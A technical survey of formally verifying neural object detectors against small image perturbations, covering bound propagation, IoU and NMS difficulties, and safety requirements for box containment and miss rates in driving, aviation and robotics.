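# Verifying Object Detectors: Missed Objects and Bounding-Box Errors under Small Input Changes

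## How a detector produces boxes, and what it means to verify one

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it. Each entry has a class (runway, car, pedestrian), a bounding box, which is an upright rectangle around the object, and a confidence score. Almost all current detectors are neural networks, and other software usually acts on their output. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) describes a landing aid in which a detector finds the runway in a camera image and later stages compute the aircraft's position from it. If the box is in the wrong place, the computed position is wrong too.

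Developers normally judge a detector by running it on a large set of test images and counting the errors. But a detector that handles a photograph correctly can fail on a copy with a little sensor noise or a shift in brightness, and there are far too many such copies to test one by one. Verification is the attempt to prove that the output stays acceptable for every copy whose changes stay within a stated limit.

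### One image through the network

In *IoUCert*, Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026) trained a runway detector on LARD, a public dataset of runway images seen from aircraft on approach. The detector is a small version of YOLOv3, a member of the widely used YOLO ("you only look once") family. Its input is a colour image of 128 × 128 pixels. The network lays two grids over the image, one with a cell every 16 pixels and one with a cell every 32, and attaches three anchor boxes to each cell. An anchor box is a fixed template; one on the coarse grid measures 50 × 35 pixels. The network therefore produces 240 candidate boxes for every image, whether or not it shows a runway.

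For each anchor the network outputs four offsets, which shift and rescale the template, plus a confidence score and a score for each class. In this version of YOLOv3 the horizontal centre and the width of the box come from

$$c_x = (2\sigma(o_x) - 0.5 + p_x)\cdot s, \qquad w = (2\sigma(o_w))^2 \cdot p_w \cdot s$$

Here $o_x$ and $o_w$ are offsets, $s$ is the cell size in pixels, $p_x$ is the cell's column counted from zero, and $p_w$ is the anchor's width measured in cells. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formulas for the vertical centre and the height have the same form.

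Suppose the cell is in column 1 and row 2 of the coarse grid, the anchor is the 50 × 35 one, and all four offsets are zero. Then $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, the centre is at (48, 80), and the box keeps the anchor's size. Its opposite corners are half a width and half a height from the centre, at (23, 62.5) and (73, 97.5). Raising the width offset from 0 to 0.2 widens the box to about 60.5 pixels and moves its left and right edges to 17.8 and 78.2. YOLOv2 and the older SSD ("single shot detector") instead put the width offset in an exponent, so equal steps in the offset multiply the width by equal factors.

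The last step has to throw most of the 240 boxes away, and for that it needs a measure of overlap. The standard one is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A) + \text{area}(B) - \text{area}(A \cap B)}$$

The shared area is subtracted because adding the two areas counts it twice. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, the boxes have areas 6 and 9 and share an area of 1, so the IoU is 1/(6 + 9 − 1) = 1/14, or about 0.07. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0. The widened box from the last paragraph has an IoU of 0.83 with the original.

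Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then filters the boxes using two thresholds. It first deletes every box whose score is below a cut-off. Next, it keeps the highest-scoring remaining box and deletes any other box of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds an overlap threshold. It repeats this step with the next-highest-scoring box until it has processed every remaining box. For their SSD runway model, Brückner and colleagues set the score cut-off at 0.15 and the overlap threshold at 0.5.

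NMS can make the reported box change abruptly when scores change only slightly. Suppose two boxes on the same runway have scores of 0.90 and 0.85 and overlap enough that NMS keeps only the first. If noise lowers the first box's score to 0.84, NMS keeps the second instead, and the reported position changes even though neither candidate has moved.

### Four ways to be wrong

To score a detector, one compares its output with the ground-truth box, which a human annotator or a simulator supplies as the correct answer. Four things can go wrong:

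- Misdetection: a real object is present, but no output box of the right class overlaps it enough.
- Localisation error: the detector finds the object, but the box is shifted or has the wrong size.
- Wrong class: the box fits, and the label is false.
- False alarm: the detector outputs a box where there is no such object.

"Enough" is defined by a third threshold, separate from the two inside NMS, which Cohen and colleagues set at an IoU of 0.5. This is fairly lenient. A box of exactly the right size can shift sideways by a third of its width, or about 17 pixels for a box 50 pixels wide, before its IoU with the ground-truth box drops to 0.5.

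The threshold also makes the first two failures harder to distinguish. Brückner and colleagues show a runway image on which a YOLOv3 model's box has an IoU of 0.89 with the ground truth, and a perturbed copy on which the IoU is 0.11. Anyone looking at the picture would say that the box has shifted, but under the definition above, this is both a misdetection and a false alarm.

Terms for detection errors vary across papers. Raviv, Elboher and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Object Detection*, put missed objects and false alarms under one heading and caption a picture of extra, non-existent objects "misdetections". A misdetection rate in one paper may therefore measure something different from a misdetection rate in another.

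### The question a verifier answers

A verification problem has two parts. The perturbation set contains all the changed versions of one image that are under consideration. The output property is the condition the detector's output must meet for each of them, for example that the highest-scoring box keeps an IoU of at least 0.5 with the ground truth.

Cohen and colleagues use three kinds of perturbation set. White noise lets every pixel value change independently by up to ε. A brightness change adds the same amount to all pixels, and a contrast change multiplies them all by the same factor. On their 256 × 256 colour images, white noise can vary 196,608 values independently, while a brightness change varies a single number.

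There are three possible answers. "Proved" means that the property holds for the whole set. A counterexample is a specific changed image that breaks the property, and anyone can check it by running the network. "Unknown" means that the method stopped without an answer or ran out of time. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains that the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, usually tries faster methods first. The verifier starts by attacking the network, following the gradient towards a violation. If the attack fails, it tries a quick proof, and if that fails too, it starts a long one.

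A proof of this kind covers one image and its neighbourhood. It implies nothing about the next photograph, even one taken a second later.

### Bounding a small network by hand

The quick proof rests on bound propagation: computing, layer by layer, limits that the network's values cannot exceed for any input in the set. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) contains a network small enough to do on paper. The first input $x_1$ lies between −1 and 2, the second input $x_2$ lies between −2 and 1, and they feed two neurons:

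$$z_1 = x_1 - 7x_2 + 6, \qquad z_2 = 5x_1 - x_2 - 7$$

The output is $f = \text{ReLU}(z_1) - \text{ReLU}(z_2)$. ReLU, the most common activation function in this work, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. We want to find the lowest value $f$ can take.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest method and tracks only a lowest and a highest value for each quantity. The lowest value of $z_1$ is −2, at $x_1 = -1$ and $x_2 = 1$, and the highest is 22. The range of $z_2$ is −13 to 5. After the ReLU, the ranges are [0, 22] and [0, 5], so the difference $f$ lies between 0 − 5 = −5 and 22 − 0 = 22.

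That is true, but the lower limit is far too pessimistic. The real minimum is −1, at $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$. IBP arrives at −5 by combining the first neuron's lowest value, 0, with the second's highest, 5, but no single input produces both. The second neuron reaches 5 only when $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = -2$, where the first neuron is at 22. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) identifies a further loss at the ReLU, where the interval keeps the end points but discards the relation between input and output. The bounds tend to get looser with more layers. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports an IBP range of [−56, 32] for another toy network whose true range is [−33.0, 18.89].

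So if the property is $f \ge -4$, IBP returns "unknown", although the property is true.

Linear relaxation does better by keeping track of the inputs. Each ReLU gets a straight line below it and a straight line above it, instead of two constants. If a neuron's input $z$ ranges from a negative $l$ to a positive $u$, the lines are

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}(z - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

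Neurons whose range does not straddle zero need no approximation, because the ReLU is a straight line over that range. These neurons are called stable, and the others unstable. Both neurons in the example are unstable.

A lower limit on $f$ needs the lower line for the first neuron, which enters with a plus sign, and the upper line for the second, which enters with a minus. With α = 1 these are $\text{ReLU}(z_1) \ge z_1$ and $\text{ReLU}(z_2) \le \tfrac{5}{18}(z_2 + 13)$. Substituting the formulas for $z_1$ and $z_2$ gives a limit in terms of the inputs alone:

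$$f \;\ge\; \frac{78 - 7x_1 - 121x_2}{18}$$

Its smallest value over the allowed inputs is −57/18, about −3.17, which proves $f \ge -4$. The bound improves because both neurons must now use the same $x_1$ and $x_2$.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced this scheme as CROWN. CROWN starts at the output and substitutes backwards, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. It also works for curved activation functions such as the sigmoid σ, and it took about a minute on one processor core for a network of over 10,000 neurons. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes α by gradient descent to tighten the limit. In the example, α = 1 is already the best choice, so the tightest limit this method can give is −3.17.

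The property $f \ge -2$ is therefore still open. Branch-and-bound settles such cases by cutting the problem into pieces. Split on the sign of $z_2$:

- Where $z_2 \le 0$, the second ReLU outputs 0, so $f = \text{ReLU}(z_1)$, which is never negative.
- Where $z_2 \ge 0$, the second ReLU outputs exactly $z_2$, so $f \ge z_1 - z_2 = 13 - 4x_1 - 6x_2$, which is never below −1.

Both pieces stay above −2, which proves the property. If the property had been $f \ge 0$, no amount of splitting would have proved it, and the correct output would have been the counterexample $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 1$.

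One split was enough here. In general, each unstable neuron can double the number of pieces, so 30 of them can produce more than a billion in the worst case. Finding the smallest harmful change to a ReLU network's input is NP-complete, as Zhang and colleagues note, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network. Verifiers are still practical because they drop a piece as soon as its bound is good enough and choose carefully where to split. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats the choice of neuron as critical to scalability. A verifier can also split the input range instead of the neurons. According to Brückner and colleagues, this works well when few inputs vary, which fits a brightness change much better than pixel noise.

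### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. IBP and CROWN are sound but incomplete, because the limits they compute are correct but sometimes too loose to settle whether the property holds. Adding branch-and-bound makes them complete, although a run may reach its time limit before it finds an answer.

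Soundness matters more than completeness to someone who has to sign off a landing system, because an unsound verifier can certify a detector that fails, while an incomplete one adds time and leaves some cases undecided. Some tools are openly unsound. SobolBox, for example, samples a network's outputs, searches for their extremes and reports a proof when the range it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes those results as "high-confidence but unsound".

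Software that implements a sound verification method can still give wrong answers. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) ran 13 tools on a common set of problems, awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked its counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer, NeuralSAT had 94, and the newcomer Agate had 955, partly because of a late bug in its code for writing out counterexamples. These counts include both harmless mistakes and false proofs, so they don't give a rate of unsoundness, but they are a good reason to ask which tool produced a certificate.

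Many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, but the network runs on a computer that rounds. Ladner and colleagues fixed one software version as the reference for checking counterexamples, but they acknowledge that for cases very close to the boundary, the result can still depend on the details of execution.

### Why detectors are harder than classifiers

For an image classifier, the usual property is that the correct class outscores every other class. This can be written as a few inequalities of the form $y_0 - y_1 > 0$, which are linear in the outputs, so the methods above apply directly. A detector has hundreds of candidate boxes, and the perturbation can change which one scores highest. If one box's score lies somewhere in [0.5, 0.9] and another's in [0.7, 0.8], either could be higher, and a proof has to cover both cases. The property also involves IoU, which multiplies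 widths by heights and divides one area by another. Cohen and colleagues point out that IoU is neither convex nor concave, nor piecewise linear like a ReLU. Its numerator and denominator also depend on the same four coordinates, so bounding them separately repeats the mistake that gave −5 in the toy example. NMS adds a further difficulty because it sorts and deletes boxes, so an arbitrarily small change in a score can swap one box for another. Researchers have mostly dealt with these difficulties by narrowing the problem. The YOLO benchmark in VNN-COMP has 845 candidate boxes on a 52 × 52 image, and its property concerns the raw network outputs, before NMS. Brückner and colleagues consider only images with a single object, where they can replace NMS by taking the highest-scoring box.

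## Deriving detection and box-accuracy requirements from hazards

A verifier checks whatever property an engineer specifies, so the engineer has to choose one that matters for safety. The usual method is to work backwards from a hazard, a situation that could hurt someone, such as a car failing to stop for a pedestrian. The engineer asks which detector errors could lead to the hazard, how large they can be before they do harm, and how often they can be allowed to happen. The engineer can't answer these questions with the IoU threshold of 0.5, which comes from benchmark practice.

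### A found object can still be dangerous

The planner in a self-driving car, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, works from the detector's list of boxes, not from the image. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) point out that a planner with no safety margin of its own may treat everything outside the boxes as free space. If a box covers only the left half of a pedestrian, such a planner may treat the space occupied by the right half as free, and the car can hit the pedestrian even though the detector found them.

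They therefore call a pedestrian detection safe only if the predicted box strictly contains the labelled one. IoU cannot show whether it does. For an object of 10 × 10 pixels, a centred 8 × 8 box and a centred 12.5 × 12.5 box both have an IoU of 0.64 (64/100 and 100/156.25), but the smaller box leaves 36% of the object uncovered while the larger one covers all of it. IoU can even rank an unsafe box above a safe one. Cheng and colleagues draw one box that cuts off part of a pedestrian and has an IoU above 0.5, and another that contains the whole person and has an IoU below 0.5.

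How much a short box matters depends on the planner. A planner that keeps half a metre away from every box can tolerate a box that is half a metre short. But the developers of the detector and the planner have to agree on that margin, and in mass-produced cars they often work for different companies. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, give this as a reason to put the requirement on the detector.

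### Distance

A rectangle in an image has no depth, so containment in the image is not enough for a detector that outputs three-dimensional boxes. Liao and colleagues require the predicted box to cover the whole object as seen from the vehicle, and also require it to be no farther away than the object. They check coverage by projecting both boxes onto the image plane. They check distance by viewing both boxes from above, where the nearest corner of the predicted box must be no farther from the vehicle than the nearest corner of the true box, and the visible front sides of the two boxes must not cross. Both checks are needed, because a box that is much too far away can still cover the object in the image if it is also much too large. The back of the object may stick out of the box, since a car approaching from the front cannot hit it there.

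The same group later named these conditions Uncompromising Spatial Constraints (USC). They also have a graded form, built from two quantities:

$$\text{IoGT} = \frac{\text{area}(P \cap G)}{\text{area}(G)}, \qquad r = \min\!\left(1, \frac{d_G}{d_P}\right)$$

IoGT, or intersection over ground truth, is the share of the true box $G$ that the prediction $P$ covers. It is 0.64 for the 8 × 8 box above and 1 for the 12.5 × 12.5 box. In the ratio $r$, $d_G$ and $d_P$ are the distances to the nearest corners of $G$ and $P$, so a predicted box loses points for being too far away but not for being too near.

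An ordinary image detector outputs no distance, but later software may compute one from the box. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, use the standard pinhole-camera formula to project objects into the image, and on flat ground one can run it backwards. If a level camera is at height $h$ and has a focal length of $f$ pixels, a point on the road at distance $d$ appears $b$ pixels below the horizon, with

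$$b = \frac{f h}{d}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = \frac{f h}{b}$$

Suppose a camera with a focal length of 1000 pixels is mounted 1.5 m above the road. A pedestrian whose box ends 50 pixels below the horizon is 1000 × 1.5 / 50 = 30 m away. If the detector puts the bottom edge 5 pixels too high, the computed distance is 1500/45 = 33.3 m, which overestimates the available road by 3.3 m. If it puts the edge 5 pixels too low, the computed distance is 27.3 m and the car brakes early.

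This error barely lowers the IoU. A person 1.7 m tall is about 57 pixels high at 30 m, so a box that is perfect except for a 5-pixel error at the feet still has an IoU of 0.91. The distance error also grows roughly with the square of the distance, and at 60 m the same 5 pixels cause an error of 15 m.

### Numbers from three worked examples

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, University of York and Bosch, 2020) derives requirements for a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case, a structured argument with its evidence, for an open-source emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, for the British standards body BSI,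 2025) works through stop-sign detection using ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 international specification on AI safety in road vehicles.

| | Range | Misses | False alarms | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauerhof and colleagues, pedestrians | 50 m | at most 1 frame in 5 | no figure | 50 cm |
| Borg and colleagues, pedestrians | 80 m | at most 7% within 50 m; at most 1 frame in 5, in 99% of five-frame sequences | at most 0.1% per image | 50 cm |
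| Hawkins, stop signs | 80 m | at most 5% of frames | under 1% of frames | 1.2 m |

The 50 m figure in the crossing study comes from braking. The team assume that a car travelling at 60 km/h loses about 20 km/h per second on a damp road, and conclude that it needs around 50 m to stop comfortably. At that rate it would stop in three seconds and 25 m. Fifty metres is how far it would travel in three seconds without braking, so the figure is twice the distance needed, whether or not the team intended that margin. The limit on missed frames is based on the component after the detector, which ignores changes that last only one frame. The team judge that 50 cm leaves enough margin, but give no calculation. This figure is demanding because, with the camera from the distance example, 50 cm at a range of 50 m corresponds to 0.3 pixels. A system would need a better source of distance than the bottom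 of a box, and the team's car does have a stereo camera.

Gauerhof and colleagues also set limits on the training and test labels. Each labelled box must include the entire pedestrian, because a detector could otherwise pass the 50 cm test against a label that leaves out an arm. No label may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian, because an oversized label marks free road as part of the pedestrian.

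The detector they trained fell far short of these requirements. Its log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over settings with different numbers of false alarms, was 29% for everyone taller than 50 pixels. For unobstructed people, it was 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels tall and 8% for those between 100 and 200 pixels. The 50 m requirement concerns distant pedestrians, who appear small in the image. The public dataset they used shows mostly people close to the car, and they could not test the one-in-five rule.

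Borg and colleagues start from two hazards. SMIRK can miss a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It can also brake for a "ghost", which can be fatal too, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. The detector has to work whenever the radar reports an object less than four seconds from collision. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, the car covers 78 m in that time, which fits the 80 m range. The team took most of the other figures from the crossing study and the worked examples in AMLAS, a York method for building such safety cases, then checked in simulation that they were workable.

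Borrowed numerical requirements are not always consistent with each other. Suppose SMIRK misses 7% of frames, the most its miss limit allows, and the misses are independent. Then 4.2% of five-frame sequences contain two or more misses, but the sequence rule permits only 1%. Meeting that rule would require a miss rate of about 3.3% or lower. Anyone verifying such a system should determine which requirement is binding.

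For stop signs, the derivation in Hawkins starts with an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing by the number of signs a car passes in that distance gives an acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The frame rate and the rules of the decision software then determine how many frames the detector must find the sign in. The steps are in the right order, but Hawkins does not state the acceptable number of misses, so a reader cannot recompute the 95%. The false-alarm limit is also hard to judge on its own. At 30 frames per second, false alarms in 1% of frames mean a false stop sign about every three seconds, so the car is safe only if later software filters out nearly all of them.

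### From frames to failures per hour

The software that processes a detector's output usually combines several frames, which can make a poor detector look adequate. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues) considers a robot arm that must stop when a person comes near. It derives a limit of fewer than $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour from industrial safety standards. The paper's detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 people in a deliberately difficult test set, a rate of 0.25. The paper concludes that nine frames are enough if the frames are statistically independent, because the probability of missing a person in $n$ consecutive frames is then $0.25^n$, which falls below $10^{-5}$ at $n = 9$.

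Misses in successive frames are not independent. The detector tested by Kurzidem and colleagues fails on a person who bends down to tie a shoe and on one who carries a large box. These conditions last longer than nine frames, so misses tend to occur together. The calculation also gives a probability per group of nine frames, while the limit is a rate per hour. At ten frames per second, an hour contains 4,000 such groups. With a person constantly in view, the detector would miss every frame in a group about once every 60 hours, even if misses were independent.

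How many misses in a row are dangerous depends on the rest of the system. In a case from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracker, which remembers objects between frames, drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) reports that the same failure probability of $10^{-3}$ harms safety more on open road than at an intersection when the car is driving fast, but less when it is driving slowly. A single maximum miss rate for all driving is therefore too strict in some situations or too lax in others.

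ISO/PAS 8800 leaves all such numbers to the developer. According to Hawkins, it requires developers to justify every requirement on the AI system and trace it to a vehicle-level requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a known cause of failure. They must also report when the system meets a requirement in only part of its input space. That clause suits formal verification, which typically succeeds on only some images.

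Most verification work studies small input changes, but they appear in this guidance mainly as an example. Kurzidem and colleagues cite a requirement that noise with an L1 norm below 0.001 may cause at most 0.01% new errors on clear images. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes to all pixel values. If those values run from 0 to 1, a total of 0.001 is less than one brightness step of one pixel in an 8-bit image, so the requirement is meaningful only if the norm is an average per pixel. A verification engineer would have to confirm which definition applies before testing the requirement.

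Aviation states its targets per flight hour and adds a Development Assurance Level from A to E, where A demands the most rigorous development process. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) explain that the neural network's share of these requirements depends on the system architecture. A network working alone must meet the entire requirement. If a simple monitor can reject the network's output, the monitor can be developed to level A and the network to something like level C. This only helps when losing the function is tolerable, and the monitor must be able to recognise a wrong output, which may take more than a range check for a camera image. Fenn and colleagues found no broadly accepted technique for determining the failure rate of a machine-learning component, so in 2023 there was no agreed way to show that a detector met a target per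 flight hour.

### Average precision and safety-weighted scores

Hawkins then combines the three stop-sign requirements into one, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90, which must also hold across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign. Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence cut-off usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarises precision over all cut-offs, and mAP is the mean of average precision over the classes. IoU normally determines what counts as a match.

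This makes testing simpler but no longer ties the requirement to an error in metres. Hawkins acknowledges the gap and asks the developer to show that a box whose IoU is too low for the mAP requirement also breaks the 1.2 m limit. A safety argument needs the converse, that every box that breaks the distance limit also fails the IoU test. The pedestrian box with an IoU of 0.91 and an error of 3.3 m is the kind of case that would disprove this. A detector can also average 0.90 while missing particular signs every time.

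The other complaint about mAP is that it counts all objects equally. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a car 10 m ahead on a collision course. Several groups have proposed scores that weight objects by danger. The score in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025), which dates from 2020, accounts for speed, orientation, distance, size and the damage a collision could do. *EPSM* (2025) scores object detection and lane detection together, because an error in one can change how much an error in the other matters.

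These scores are inconsistent. In *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) compared two of them on nuScenes, a public dataset of driving scenes. The Object Criticality Model weights each object by its distance, its time to collision and whether its path crosses the car's, and computes weighted precision and recall. Planning KL-divergence (PKL) runs a planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measures how far the two plans differ. Over 894 scenes, the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.32. It reached 0.60 when the researchers used only scenes with at most four objects and deleted some correct detections. In one scene, PKL improved slightly when they deleted the detection of the nearest car. A planner-based score depends on the planner, and can understate a serious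 miss if the plan happens to change little.

Kaul and colleagues measure the consequences of errors in physical units. For a missed object, they compute the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment of the miss. For a phantom object, they add up the speed the car would lose by braking for it. By their thresholds, between 65% and 93% of errors are not critical. Comparing systems by total speed loss can also reverse a ranking based on error counts. On cars in nuScenes, AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom tracks than CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172), but its tracks lasted longer and led to a greater total speed loss (60,242 m/s against 39,955 m/s).

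The method ignores lanes, and about 90% of the cars in nuScenes that it counted as critical misses were outside the ego vehicle's path. It also counts a detection as a miss if its centre is more than 2 m from the true one, so an object detected 2.1 m out of place can receive the same score as one the detector never found. The method's developers acknowledge these limitations. They recommend using the scores to find failures worth studying and advise against using them for certification.

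The best evidence on whether any of these scores predicts accidents concerns USC. Liao and colleagues (2026) report how strongly several scores correlate with the collision rate in simulated driving: 0.699 for mAP, 0.806 for the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines mAP with several kinds of box error, and 0.814 for USC. Coverage and distance alone thus do hardly better than a good conventional score, but averaging USC with NDS raises the correlation to 0.925. This gives some support for requiring accuracy alongside containment.

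### The case against strict containment

A detector could satisfy the containment and distance conditions by always placing a huge box directly in front of the car, an example given by Liao and colleagues, but the car would never move. Real systems fail in milder ways. For example, an oversized box around a parked car can extend into the lane and make the planner brake or swerve when the lane is clear. Hawkins treats unnecessary stops as a hazard because the car behind may run into the one that stops. In one nuScenes recording from Kaul and colleagues, a phantom object stayed ahead of a car travelling at about 8 m/s for 19 seconds. The braking needed to respond to it amounted to a speed reduction of 7.2 m/s, enough to bring the car almost to a halt.

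The harm from an unnecessary stop depends on the machine. A robot arm that stops unnecessarily loses production time, while a car that does so on a fast road may cause a crash. For a landing aid, a runway box that is too large also gives a wrong aircraft position, so requiring the predicted box to contain the runway is not a cautious choice.

Strict containment also fails accurate detectors, because a box that falls one pixel short on one side fails just as a complete miss does. Detectors learn to match the label, so each edge tends to land slightly inside it about as often as slightly outside. If the four edges err independently, only about one box in sixteen contains its label, however small the errors are. Developers can restore containment by enlarging every predicted box, but larger boxes can cause needless braking, so developers have to decide how much of it to accept.

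One compromise is to care most about the side of the object that the car could hit. Liao and colleagues do this with ego-centric IoU, which gives each point of the true box the weight

$$\omega = \left(\frac{\text{distance from the car to the object's centre}}{\text{distance from the car to the point}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With α = 2 and an object centred 10 m away, a point at 8 m counts 1.56 times as much as the centre. When this measure was added to the training of SparseDrive, a network that handles both detection and planning, the collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078% with α = 4, even though the ordinary IoU of the boxes dropped slightly, from 43.97% to 43.51%. These figures are averages over ten training runs.

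A verifier needs a pass-or-fail condition, however, and a weighted average doesn't supply one by itself. Gauerhof and colleagues require a labelled box to cover the whole object and be at most 10% larger in each dimension. The same limits would work for predicted boxes. For a 10 × 10 object, they allow boxes up to 11 × 11, so every box that passes has an IoU of at least 100/121, or about 0.83. An IoU limit of 0.83 would not ensure that the box covers the whole object, because a centred 9.2 × 9.2 box has an IoU of 0.85 but leaves 15% of the object uncovered.

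## Stating the requirement as a property that can be checked

Before a verifier can check a requirement, an engineer must specify which of the hundreds of candidate boxes has to be right, what to compare that box with, how closely the two must match, and which changes to the image to allow. Researchers have made these choices differently, so two detectors described as "verified" may have been checked against very different properties.

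### Which box must be right

Let $x'$ be any image in the perturbation set $P$. Candidate number $i$ has a box $b_i(x')$, a confidence score $s_i(x')$ and a class $c_i(x')$. The real object has a ground-truth box $G$ and a class $c_G$. Call the candidate good on $x'$ if

$$\text{IoU}(b_i(x'), G) \ge \tau, \qquad c_i(x') = c_G, \qquad s_i(x') \ge \theta$$

where τ is the required overlap and θ is the score cut-off. Most published properties are versions of one of these:

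- Fixed box: one candidate, chosen in advance, is good on every $x'$ in $P$.
- Top box: on every $x'$ in $P$, the highest-scoring candidate is good.
- Surviving box: on every $x'$ in $P$, NMS keeps at least one good candidate.

The fixed-box property is the easiest to check because the verifier only has to bound the outputs for one candidate. The natural choice is the candidate that produced the reported box on the clean image.

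An image can satisfy one of these properties and violate another. Suppose two candidates of the right class lie near an object, and τ and θ are both 0.5. Box A has an IoU of 0.85 with the object and box B has 0.40. On the clean image, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.60. A perturbation leaves both boxes in place but changes the scores to 0.55 and 0.62. A is still good, so the fixed-box property holds for this image. The top-box property fails because B now has the highest score and its IoU is too low.

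Whether the surviving-box property holds depends on how much A and B overlap. NMS keeps B, then deletes A if their IoU exceeds the overlap threshold η, say 0.5. Suppose all the boxes have the same height, the object spans pixels 0 to 85 horizontally, and A spans 0 to 100. If B spans 45 to 100, its IoU with A is 0.55, so NMS deletes A and the detector misses the object. If B spans 0 to 34, its IoU with A is 0.34, so A survives. In both cases B has an IoU of 0.40 with the object.

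With the same thresholds, the top-box property implies the surviving-box property, since NMS always keeps the highest-scoring box. The fixed-box property implies neither, but it can come close. The quantity 1 − IoU obeys the triangle inequality, so any box B that makes NMS delete A must satisfy

$$\text{IoU}(B, G) \;\ge\; \text{IoU}(A, G) + \eta - 1$$

In the example, this guarantees an IoU of only 0.35, which is too low to help. But suppose the system uses η = 0.7 and a verifier proves that A always has an IoU of at least 0.8, the right class and a high enough score. Then either A or the box that displaces it has an IoU of at least 0.5, so the fixed-box proof, which takes little computation, also establishes the surviving-box property. The drawback is that a higher η lets more duplicate boxes through.

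The choice of property should depend on how the next component uses the boxes. A landing aid that computes its position from the highest-scoring box needs the top-box property. A planner that steers around every reported box only needs a good box to be among them, although an extra wrong box may make it brake. The top-box property is not enough when several objects are in view, because only one of them can have the highest-scoring box.

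### Six published properties

Cohen and colleagues' method, VerifIoU, avoids the choice because its networks output a single box. Aubard, Antal and colleagues (2024), in *ROSAR*, study a detector that finds walls in sonar images from underwater vehicles, and check one reported box at a time. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, include NMS but accept a small share of failures. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a YOLO benchmark that allows any candidate to count. In the notation above, the six properties are:

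| Work | Condition on each $x'$ in $P$ | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (VerifIoU) | $\text{IoU}(b(x'), G) \ge \tau$ for the only box | ground truth |
| Raviv and colleagues | every output box matches exactly one object with $\text{IoU} > \tau$, and every object matches exactly one box | ground truth, but clean output when judging a shifted box |
| Aubard and colleagues (ROSAR) | $s_k(x') \ge \theta$ and $c_k(x') = c_k(x)$ for a fixed candidate $k$, where $x$ is the clean image | clean output |
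| Kaulen and colleagues (YOLO benchmark) | some candidate $i$ predicts the same object with $s_i(x') > \theta$ | "the same object" |
| Brückner and colleagues (IoUCert) | the top candidate has $\text{IoU} \ge \tau$, the right class and a high enough class score | ground truth |
| Liu and colleagues | NMS keeps some $i$ with $\text{IoU}(b_i(x'), G) \ge \tau$ and $c_i(x') = c_G$, with probability at least $1-\alpha$ over random $x'$ | ground truth |

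ROSAR's condition does not include IoU, so it rules out a lost or relabelled box but does not limit localisation error. A perturbation could move the box to the other side of the image, and the property would still hold as long as the score and class met the condition.

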